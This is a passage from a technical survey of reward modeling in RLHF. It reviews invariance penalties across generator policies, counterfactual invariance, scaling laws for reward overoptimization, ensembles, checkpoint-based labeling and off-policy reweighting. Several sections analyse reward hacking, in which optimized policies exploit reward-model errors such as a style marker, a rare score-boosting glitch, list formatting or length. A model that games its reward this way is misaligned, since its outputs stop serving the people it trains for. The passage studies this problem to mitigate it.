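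One could fix this by comparing excess losses, meaning the loss in each environment minus the lowest achievable loss there. The true reward has an excess loss of zero in every environment. The lowest achievable loss is unknown in practice, but collecting several independent labels per pair would help to estimate it by showing how often people disagree about the same two texts.

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, leave the reward model as it is and train the policy to earn the same expected reward on every group of data. A classifier learns, without group labels, the grouping under which rewards differ most. Training then concentrates on the group where the policy does badly and loosens the KL penalty there. They report that this beats PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF,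 for a general assistant and for summarization.

Their result is little evidence on whether reward models should ignore generators, because the groups all come from a single policy's output. The aim also has a problem, because score levels aren't comparable across prompts. If the reward model scored legal answers 3 points lower than equally good recipes, the method of Zheng and colleagues could treat law as the harder group.

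### Independence depends on what causes what

If equal distributions are wrong in general, we need to know when they are right. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, answer this by starting from single texts. Let $Z$ be something that shouldn't influence a prediction, and let $X(z)$ be the text as it would have been if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

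$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Nobody observes both versions of a text, so they work out which patterns a counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The answer depends on how the data came about:

| Origin of the data | Example | What must not depend on $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links $Z$ to the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. $Z$ is how positive the review is. | The distribution of predictions |
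| The text causes the label, and the selection of examples links $Z$ to the label | A dataset keeps positive reviews only if readers found them helpful. | The distribution of predictions among texts with the same label |
| The label causes the text | A critic's star rating shapes the review. $Z$ is the film's genre. | The distribution of predictions among texts with the same label |

The second row also assumes that $Z$ affects nothing in the text that matters to the label.

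Imposing the wrong condition can lower a model's accuracy or make it more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon reviews to carry a meaningless signal, then trained models to predict the review score. In this dataset, the label causes the text. Matching the distributions of predictions within each label reduced the share of predictions that flipped with the signal to 1.4%. Matching the overall distributions reduced it to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. In another dataset where the label causes the text, matching the overall distributions made models more sensitive to irrelevant changes than using no penalty.

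Requiring marginal invariance with the generating policy as $Z$ would be a mistake, even though the first row of the table seems to recommend it for preference data, where the text causes the label. If Flan-T5-XXL had answered in GPT-4's place, the answer would have named a different South African president, so its score should change. Veitch and colleagues warn against reading $Z$ as a label for the source of the data. They give the example of the website a review came from, and they don't expect a review's quality to be the same whichever website it appears on.

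A signature is a better choice for $Z$. Adding or removing S's marker doesn't change a response's true reward, so the true reward is counterfactually invariant to the marker. Yet the true reward averages 1.6 for responses with the marker and 0.8 for those without. The table doesn't apply here because the theorem behind it assumes that $Z$ is statistically independent of every part of the text that it doesn't influence. S violates this assumption by both writing the marker and writing good responses more often. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when such a common cause exists. Preference data from several generators will normally have one, because each generator has its own style and its own level of quality.

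Comparing responses only within the same label, chosen or rejected, narrows the gap between S and W but doesn't close it. Among the responses that people chose in cross-policy pairs, S's have an average true reward of 1.79 and W's 1.33, a gap of 0.46 instead of 0.8. Among the rejected responses, the gap is still 0.73. The gaps remain because winning is only a noisy sign of quality, so a response from S that lost is more likely to have been good than one from W that lost.

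Counterfactual invariance can also be too strict. Veitch and colleagues show that it excludes any feature that $Z$ influences, even one that helps to predict the label in every domain. For example, a reward model that was counterfactually invariant to length could not reward any extra coverage that makes a longer summary better.

### Matching features across domains

The best results for marginal invariance in language reward models come from cases without an obvious quality gap. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, David Wu and Sanjiban Choudhury match the features of a labeled source domain to those of an unlabeled target domain. A second output of the reward model, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one feature distribution into the other. Training then adjusts the features to reduce that distance. The comparison pools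 chosen and rejected responses, so the method matches the overall distributions of the two domains.

They tested it with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on four kinds of transfer. The first three rows give accuracy on preference pairs, and the last row gives a rank correlation with essay scores.

| Transfer | Source labels only | With matched features | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
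| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal to noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labeled examples to the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short argument fragments to long essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Matching features worked as well across languages as having labels in the target language. But the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were translations of answers from the same Reddit forums as the English ones, so good and bad answers should have been about equally common in the translated and English texts. The formal texts were rewritten forum answers, and the ten examples came from the same dataset as the target. In all three cases the true reward would roughly satisfy the requirement.

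Source and target differ in more than form only in the essay experiment. There, matching closed only about a seventh of the gap to training on target labels, and a simpler method, which added a language-modeling loss on the chosen responses, reached the same rank correlation. Wu and Choudhury did not test transfer between generators, and their experiments give no reason to expect similar gains for two generators of clearly different quality.

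### Targeting named features

Developers can penalize specific features they distrust, such as length, instead of making a reward model ignore which policy wrote a response. This avoids the worst mistake, which is penalizing accuracy, since a length penalty doesn't directly lower GPT-4's score for naming the right president. The approach only works for biases that someone has thought of.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, adapt the approach of Veitch and colleagues to reward models. They sort responses into bins by a feature such as length and penalize the maximum mean discrepancy between each pair of bins. One variant compares all responses, and the other compares chosen and rejected responses separately. They report that the method reduces biases toward length, flattery, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups.

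Their test for flattery shows that whether the true reward meets the requirement depends on how a bias enters the data. Each question included a user's guess at the answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response in 80% of the pairs and in front of the rejected one in the other 20%. Prefixed responses are therefore better on average, so the true reward violates the variant that compares all responses. It satisfies the other variant because the researchers added the prefix according to the label alone. In data from several generators, style and quality are linked before anyone labels a pair, so the separate comparison wouldn't fully remove the conflict, as the remaining gaps of 0.46 and 0.73 between S and W showed.

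*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) handles several features at once. Its method, PRISM, is unrelated to the PRISM dataset. The method changes the usual loss in two ways. First, it measures how similar the chosen and rejected responses are on the listed features, and subtracts a multiple of that similarity from their score difference. The similarity is a kernel that is close to 1 for similar pairs and close to 0 for very different ones. The reward model therefore has to score pairs that look alike on those features further apart, which pushes it to find other differences. Second, the method penalizes the squared correlation between the scores and each listed feature within a training batch.

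The correlation penalty is a marginal requirement on each feature, so it has the same flaw as the others. In the invented dataset, the true reward has a correlation of 0.41 with S's marker and would incur a penalty of 0.17. Ye and colleagues make this worse by penalizing correlation with helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, as well as with length, vocabulary and flattery. A reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness, so penalizing that correlation works against the purpose of training. The penalty's weight never exceeds 0.1, which limits the damage.

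The kernel method scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model and 87.0 for the best competing method. On RM-Bench, its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, and it averaged 71.0% accuracy, slightly above the next best model's 70.1%. But on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more impressive style, it was right only 46.9% of the time, which is below chance and lower than one competitor's 53.0%. Removing a correlation across many responses evidently didn't stop the model from ranking individual pairs by style. Fein and colleagues had found the same discrepancy with an earlier correction for length.

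### Matching on quality

Another repair is to compare policies only on responses with the same quality rating. In the invented dataset, the true reward passes this test because good responses from S and W both score 2. A reward model that adds a bonus of 0.629 for the marker fails it by that same amount. This is within-label matching from domain adaptation, with the quality rating as the label.

The effect of matching on ratings depends heavily on their accuracy. If raters classify responses correctly 80% of the time, the average true rewards of S and W still differ by 0.43 among responses rated good and by 0.71 among those rated bad, so matching would still penalize S for being better. With 95% accuracy, the gaps shrink to 0.12 and 0.28.

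Ratings this good would be more useful as training data than as the basis for a penalty. Matching is probably better suited to testing a finished reward model. A few hundred responses, each with several careful ratings, could be enough to find a large unearned bonus.

### Rewriting answers in another style

Restyling comes closest to the definition of counterfactual invariance. A developer takes an answer from Flan-T5-XXL, rewrites it in GPT-4's style without changing its content, and requires the reward model to give both versions the same score. The quality gap between the two policies doesn't matter, because the developer is comparing two versions of one answer. In the invented dataset, adding the marker to W's responses exposes the unearned bonus and leaves the true reward unchanged.

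It is hard to change only a response's style, and Fein and colleagues consider style and content entangled. A language model asked to rewrite a Flan-T5-XXL answer might also correct the president's name, and the reward model would then learn that correct names don't matter. People can check a rewrite by comparing it with the original. If they prefer the rewritten version clearly more or less than half the time, the rewriting changed something that matters. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected this kind of judgment for features such as jargon and lists.

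Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar technique in a setting where answers are easy to rewrite. They want a model to give equally good answers to two prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender. Because they can't directly compare rewards for different prompts, they use fixed rules to swap the demographic words in an answer, such as "she" for "he", and score both answers under the same prompt. They report that training the policy to close the remaining gap in scores reduces differences between groups and preserves overall quality.

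Two features of Demir and colleagues' method would be hard to copy for generators. The method changes text by a fixed rule, and no such rule can turn Flan-T5-XXL's style into GPT-4's. They also labeled each of about 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the demographic detail should affect the answer, and required equal rewards only where it shouldn't. A medical question, for example, may need a different answer for a man and a woman. A penalty on generator identity would need the same kind of decision for every habit that differs between two policies.

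### Training a reward model to tell policies apart

All these methods treat information about the generator as unwanted. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that uses this information. POLAR first trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses come from the same policy. The model sees a prompt, a reference response, and two candidates, one from the same policy as the reference and one from another policy drawn from a varied pool of language models. It learns to score the candidate from the reference's policy higher. This stage needs no human judgment, so the training data can be very large.

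The model then learns from human preferences. People rank three responses that one policy generated for the same prompt. The best becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the model compares each new response with a reference answer that people consider good.

Dou and colleagues report that their seven-billion-parameter model reached a preference accuracy of 81.0% on science and technology tasks, compared with 54.8% for leading reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. They also report that reinforcement learning with POLAR models raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 64.5% to 70.5%.

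This is good evidence that a reward model can be useful without being invariant to which policy generated a response. Adversarial training would have removed the features that distinguish policies, including many that also distinguish good answers from bad ones. The design also limits one of the risks, because each human ranking covers responses from a single policy, so the model can't learn a fixed bonus for a particular policy from the preference labels.

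However, the results don't show that signatures are harmless. POLAR is given a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model isn't, and some of the gain may come from that. Its first stage also rewards any resemblance to the reference. If GPT-4 wrote the reference, a remark about its last update makes a candidate look more like the reference, and the later rankings may not completely remove this preference. A direct test would be to add such signatures to wrong answers and check whether their scores rise.

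Dou and colleagues justify their approach by rearranging the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, which also reveals a basic limit of marginal invariance. With $\pi_0$ as the starting policy and $\pi^*$ as the best one,

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

so a reward always amounts to a comparison between two policies. Averaging this over each policy's responses and subtracting gives

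$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two policies are the same. For instance, if we start from W and train on the true reward with $\beta=1$, the share of good responses rises from 40% to 83%, and the average reward rises by 0.86. A reward model can therefore give the starting policy and the optimized policy the same average score only if training on it leaves the policy unchanged.

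## Whether invariance reaches the policy that reinforcement learning produces

Unlike marginal invariance, conditional invariance lets a reward model score a better policy higher. But a reward model can satisfy conditional invariance for every policy in the training data and still violate it for the policy that reinforcement learning produces.

The new policy differs from the training policies because it results from a search for responses that the reward model scores highly. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the search finds both kinds. The training policies mostly wrote their responses without any influence from this reward model, so there was no particular reason to expect its errors to favor those responses.

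### Choosing the best of 16

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true reward plus an independent normal error, also with variance 1.

The highest of 16 independent standard normal values averages 1.77, so a developer who could see the true rewards would gain 1.77 points. The scores have a variance of 2, so the highest of 16 scores averages $1.77\times\sqrt2=2.50$. True reward and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for 1.25 points of this total. The chosen response is therefore only 1.25 points better than average.

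Now suppose that half of the error variance comes from features whose link to preference varied across the training policies, and that an invariance penalty removes exactly this half. The gain in true reward becomes

$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+0.5}}=1.44$$

This recovers just over a third of what was lost to the errors. The developer could get the same gain from the original reward model by choosing the best of 30 responses instead of 16.

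The calculation assumes that the penalty removes only error. If it also removes features that reflect real quality, the benefit shrinks quickly. Once the removed features account for more than 19% of the variance in true reward, the developer would have done better without the penalty.

Selecting responses by score alone changes how often each score occurs, but not the true reward to expect at a given score. Responses that score 2 have an average true reward of 1, both among all the policy's responses and among the winners of best-of-16 comparisons. About 4% of ordinary responses score at least 2.50, the average for a best-of-16 winner, so a training set could easily include many of them. Only about 0.06% reach 4.58, the average for the best of 1,000.

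Reinforcement learning can go much further. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy in this example would score 20 on average, 14 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. An invariance penalty averages over training pairs, none of which would contain a response that scores this high.

### Measuring the fall in true reward

More selection always helps in the best-of-$n$ example, because the average true reward stays at half the score. The average true reward reaches 2.29 for the best of 1,000 and keeps rising as $n$ grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that independent normal errors make the true gain smaller than the gain in score but never make the true reward fall.

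In their experiments, it did fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgment. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against these smaller models and measured the gold reward. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

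$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ describes the early rise and $b$ the later decline, with separate values for each method. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, best-of-$n$ sampling gains the most at a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 responses, and the whole gain is gone at a divergence of 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n=60{,}000$.

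Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimization. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which evidently still overoptimize even though they don't train a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

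*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the role of data, which had remained unclear, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest achievable gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore mainly rules out much faster growth, such as $\sqrt M$, which explained 80.3%. It added comparisons by adding prompts, so the growth may partly come from the variety of prompts.

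Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy rather than training a new one. The most optimization they applied was picking the best of 8,192 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8. The summarization policy that Stiennon and colleagues deliberately over-optimized reached 250.

They also prove a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

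Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Best-of-16 sampling has a divergence of 1.84, so it can't raise true reward by more than 1.92 standard deviations, even with a perfect reward model. The limit from $M$ holds however developers train the reward model, including with an invariance penalty. But the proof assumes that knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's, whereas real reward models learn from features that many responses share.

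What matters most for invariance is that the training responses in these experiments came from the policy itself. Gao and colleagues labeled pairs of responses from the policy, not from a pool of unrelated models. Aouad and colleagues sampled every training response from the four-billion-parameter Qwen model that they later optimized. Differences between generators therefore can't explain why the gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and a penalty that compares generators would have had no effect because there was only one.

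### Errors that the training policies expose

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to responses outside the training distribution, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. They expect selecting for noise, as in the best-of-16 example, to slow the rise in true reward. They expect much the same effect from selecting for a feature that correlates with quality without causing it, such as the strong policy S's marker in the invented dataset. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not measure these effects separately. If it is right, removing signatures would make optimization more efficient but leave the main cause of the decline in place.

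A rare glitch shows how such a decline can happen. Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 contains a string of text that adds 20 points to the score, while the response's true reward is −2. A response with the glitch practically always wins, so best-of-$n$ sampling gives these average true rewards:

| Responses to choose from | Normal errors only | With the glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
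| 1,000 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

A glitch this common would appear many times in a large preference dataset, and the labels could teach the reward model not to reward it. But if only 1 response in 100 million contained it, it would almost certainly be missing from the training data. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy under the reinforcement learning objective would multiply its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and write it in 83% of responses. An actual training run might never sample this glitch, but it could find others that are less rare.

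An invariance penalty can remove an error only if the feature responsible appears in the training policies' responses and its link to preference differs between environments. The glitch does not meet the first condition. A preference for length can fail the second if no training policy writes answers long enough to put people off, as in the earlier example with 40-word and 80-word answers. Adding a policy that writes longer answers could expose this error, so a varied pool of training policies also helps with some failures outside the original distribution.

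The same limit applies to any penalty that depends only on the scores of training responses. Two reward models that give all those responses the same scores receive the same penalty, even if they score other responses very differently.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models can differ in this way. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, pairing each of five pretraining seeds with each of five fine-tuning seeds. The models performed almost identically on held-out data like the training data. On summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

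Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the top few responses often have similar scores. More tellingly, other reward models scored the chosen responses lower than the model that chose them did, especially when the other models came from a different pretraining run. During reinforcement learning, the models also agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's responses, particularly under a weak KL penalty. Part of this decline could be because the responses became more alike and therefore harder to rank.

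Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five differently pretrained reward models. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the summaries selected by average score beat the original policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those selected by a single model. Unlike invariance, averaging reduces errors that vary between reward models. If half the error variance in the best-of-16 example is common to all five models and half is independent, averaging raises the gain from 1.25 to 1.40, close to the 1.44 from invariance.

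Neither method helps with errors that all the reward models share and the training policies don't expose. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly 50% of responses were lists for the ensemble and for three of its five members. One language model had written all the training responses, so generators couldn't be compared, and the similar shares among preferred and rejected responses gave little sign that the reward models would favor lists so strongly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people often like lists, so some of this increase may have been an improvement, but the training data didn't show how many lists would be too many.

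### A separate term for reward shift

The bound by Tang and colleagues separates this problem from other sources of error. It limits the difference between the objective that developers measure for an optimized policy and the value it would have with the true reward and an exact KL penalty. The difference is at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling error, which comes from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses
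- reward shift, which is the ceiling given earlier, the root-mean-square training error times $C=\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$
- clipping error, which comes from limiting extreme values when calculating the KL penalty.

A larger test reduces only the sampling term. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, a KL coefficient of 0.05 and a clipping threshold of 5, the sampling term is 0.105 at 95% confidence, for rewards between 0 and 1. With 4,000 prompts, it falls to 0.053. The reward shift term stays the same, because testing the policy on more prompts doesn't correct the reward model.

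For best-of-$n$ sampling from the policy that supplied the training data, we can calculate $C$ exactly:

$$C=\frac{n}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

This is 2.87 for $n=16$. In the normal example, the root-mean-square error is 1, so the bound is also 2.87, but the chosen response's average error is only 1.25. The bound is higher because it covers the worst case, in which the errors line up perfectly with the responses that optimization favors.

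The bound covers the worst case, so it can't show the benefit that invariance is meant to provide. For a given optimized policy, $C$ depends only on that policy and the training distribution, not on the reward model. With plenty of data, pooled training already makes the average training error about as small as the model class allows. An invariance penalty can increase that error by removing a marker that helps predict preferences across the training policies. The bound would then get worse, even if the penalty removed the feature that reinforcement learning would have exploited.

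The bound is tighter when the training data is closer to the optimized policy. Tang and colleagues allow the training distribution to be a mixture of several policies. If the optimized policy had supplied a tenth of the responses for the same prompts, $C$ would be at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, however different the other policies were. The optimized policy doesn't exist before reinforcement learning, but a late checkpoint from the same run may approximate it well.

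### Checkpoints as environments

Checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run should expose some reward model errors that a pool of unrelated models would miss, because the differences among unrelated models have nothing to do with the reward model's weaknesses. A checkpoint differs from the starting policy partly because training has reinforced responses that exploit those weaknesses. Human labels on its responses therefore cover the features that the policy is learning to exploit.

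For example, the reward model that relied only on S's marker had no IRM penalty on any of the pairs from S and the weak policy W, but reinforcement learning against it produced a policy that wrote the marker in 84.5% of its responses without writing more good ones. On comparisons between that policy and W, the penalty was 0.0065. An unrelated model that writes the marker without S's quality would also reveal the error, but someone would have to include it by luck or foresight, whereas reinforcement learning produces such a model automatically.

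Much of this benefit comes from the new labels and doesn't require an invariance penalty. If a developer adds as many comparisons between the checkpoint and W as there are between S and W, pooled training lowers the marker's bonus from 0.629 to 0.33. A strong enough penalty would lower it to nearly zero. The case for invariance is therefore strongest when old comparisons between unrelated models greatly outnumber the new ones and keep the bonus high.

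Early checkpoints are safer to train on, but they also barely reveal the error, and later ones reveal it only after it has damaged the policy. The glitch began in 1 of 100 million responses. With a KL coefficient of 2, the best policy would produce it about once in 4,500 responses, which labelers might easily miss. The share would be about 3% with a coefficient of 1.33 and 83% with a coefficient of 1. Neighboring checkpoints may also be too similar to serve as useful separate environments.

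A calculation by Gao and colleagues gives some indirect support for using checkpoints. They considered training in $k$ rounds, each with fresh labels and a new reward model. Under their formula, this increases the final gold reward by $b\,d\log k$. The increase counteracts the decline but leaves $a$ unchanged, so it doesn't help with errors that act like noise. They assume that the constants stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in different rounds add up, and they leave testing both assumptions to later experiments. The calculation also doesn't include an invariance penalty.

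Some datasets, such as those from Stiennon and colleagues and from NVIDIA, already include responses from intermediate models. A useful experiment would be to train reward models on equal numbers of labeled responses from checkpoints and from unrelated models, with and without the penalty, and then optimize a new policy against each. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

### Why one reward model doesn't suit every policy

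A reward model that judged all generators equally accurately might still not train them equally well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the most widely used accuracy test, tended to produce worse results after reinforcement learning.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. Scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-$n$ sampling. They were also a useful guide for reinforcement learning, but the best reward model depended on the training setup. Results could get significantly worse if the reward model and the policy started from different lineages of language models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise against simply choosing the highest-scoring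 reward model.

This result can be reconciled with the concern that reward models favor their own lineage. A constant bonus for a lineage does little harm while a policy from that lineage is learning from comparisons between its own responses, because every response gets the bonus. The bonus might even discourage the policy from drifting into unfamiliar text, though this is speculation. Shared pretraining could also help the reward model detect differences that matter for that policy. Whatever the reason, the result concerns how well a reward model and a policy fit together, and making the reward model invariant across the policies in its training data wouldn't necessarily change that fit.

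The speed of learning is another reason why an accurate reward model can teach a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyzes how the probability of a response changes during training. In the simplest case, with a separate adjustable number for every response and no KL penalty, the rate of change for one prompt is

$$\frac{d\pi(y)}{dt}=\pi(y)\Big[\pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)-\sum_{y'}\pi(y')^2\big(r(y')-V\big)\Big]$$

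where $V$ is the policy's average reward. If there are only two possible responses, and the policy writes the better one with probability $p$, this becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between their rewards. Accuracy depends only on whether $\Delta$ has the right sign, but the speed of learning depends on its size and on the policy. With $\Delta=2$, a policy that writes the better response 40% of the time initially learns at a rate of 0.23. A policy that writes it 1% of the time learns at a rate of 0.0004, nearly 600 times more slowly, from the same perfectly accurate reward model.

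A reward model that scores the better response only 0.2 points higher would be just as accurate as one that scores it 2 points higher, but a policy would learn from it ten times more slowly. If all its score differences were equally small, a developer could fix this by multiplying the scores by ten. Rescaling doesn't help when the reward model gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

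An invariance penalty can slow a policy's learning by removing the features that distinguish that policy's good responses from its bad ones. If the remaining features still rank most pairs correctly but by small margins, the score on a benchmark that counts correct choices would drop little. To test whether any policy learns more slowly, researchers could train one from each lineage with the penalized reward model and compare the results with those from pooled training.

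## Adapting the reward model to the current policy instead

If one reward model can't be accurate for every policy, developers can refit it as the policy changes so that it is accurate for the responses the policy currently generates. It may then be wrong about responses the policy no longer generates, but those matter much less for training.

The earlier example about length shows what this can achieve. There, the true reward is $-((L-100)/50)^2$ and the reward model must be a straight line, so only a flat line suits policies on both sides of 100 words. Suppose instead that in each round, labelers compare an answer 20 words shorter than the policy's average length $m$ with one 20 words longer. The line that fits their choices has a slope of

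$$-0.0008\,(m-100)$$

per word, which always points toward 100. Suppose also that answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 words, that $\beta=1$, and that the KL penalty applies to the distance from the previous round's policy. Each round then changes the average length by $25^2=625$ times the slope:

| After round | Average length, line refitted each round | Average length, original line kept |
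|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 120 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 140 |

With refitting, the average length approaches 100 words, even though no line matches the true reward. Without refitting, the average grows by 20 words every round and overshoots 100. But after two rounds, the original line has brought the average closer to 100 than refitting has, so a short experiment could wrongly suggest that refitting is unnecessary.

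### Reweighting the old labels

Collecting new labels in every round is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues propose a method that refits the reward model using only existing labels.

When a reward model is misspecified, the parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses are usually not the best ones for the current policy $\pi_i$, and more labels on the old responses don't change that.

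Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling, multiplies each old pair's loss by a weight, which is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy $\pi_1$:

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_2\mid x)}$$

The probability of the preference cancels because people judge the same two texts the same way whichever policy wrote them. With these importance weights, the average loss on the old pairs equals the average loss on new pairs from the current policy.

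In principle, this weighting can remove the reward for a signature without new labels. In the invented dataset, reinforcement learning against the marker-only reward model produced a policy that writes the marker in 84.5% of its responses but writes good responses only 40% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong policy S. If a developer knows how probable each response was under the policy that wrote it, the weights count each of S's bad responses six times as much as each of its good ones. Marked responses are then good 40% of the time in the weighted data and win half their comparisons with responses from the weak policy W, so the marker's best bonus falls from 0.629 to 0.

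The cost is that a few pairs can dominate. $N$ weighted pairs are worth roughly $N/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ unweighted ones, provided the weights average 1. In the marker example, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=2$, so 1,000 labels are worth 500. For language models the loss is far greater, because Jensen's inequality implies that

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2]\ge e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the current policy's divergence from the starting one. At a divergence of 10, the right-hand side is about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues trained on 278,496 pairs, which by this measure would be worth less than a single pair.

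Their error bound has the same weakness. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted reward model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $W$ is the largest weight, $C$ is the largest possible loss on a pair, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the class of reward models can fit random noise. If $C=5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 0.026 for their dataset when no weight exceeds 1. If the largest weight is 100, the term is 2.6, which guarantees nothing, since guessing costs only 0.693. Even when the bound is tight, it compares the reward model with the best one in its class and not with the true reward.

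To keep the weights under control, Ackermann and colleagues flatten them. If $\rho$ is the exact weight, they use

$$\left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \alpha=0.9,\quad \eta=0.001$$

They retrain the reward model with new weights only once every 100,000 responses generated in training, and at the same time make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. They also reset the optimizer and the value network, which estimates the expected reward, before continuing.

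### What the experiments support

In these experiments, the gold reward model, which had eight billion parameters, labeled the training pairs and later judged how often each policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses. TL;DR is the Reddit summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues, and the chatbot task uses short instructions.

| Task | Policy | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
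|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Ordinary training means PPO for every model except the largest, which uses GRPO, a variant without a value network. The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains on summarization are large and consistent. They also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%. For Pythia 1B, the whole procedure took 19% longer than PPO.

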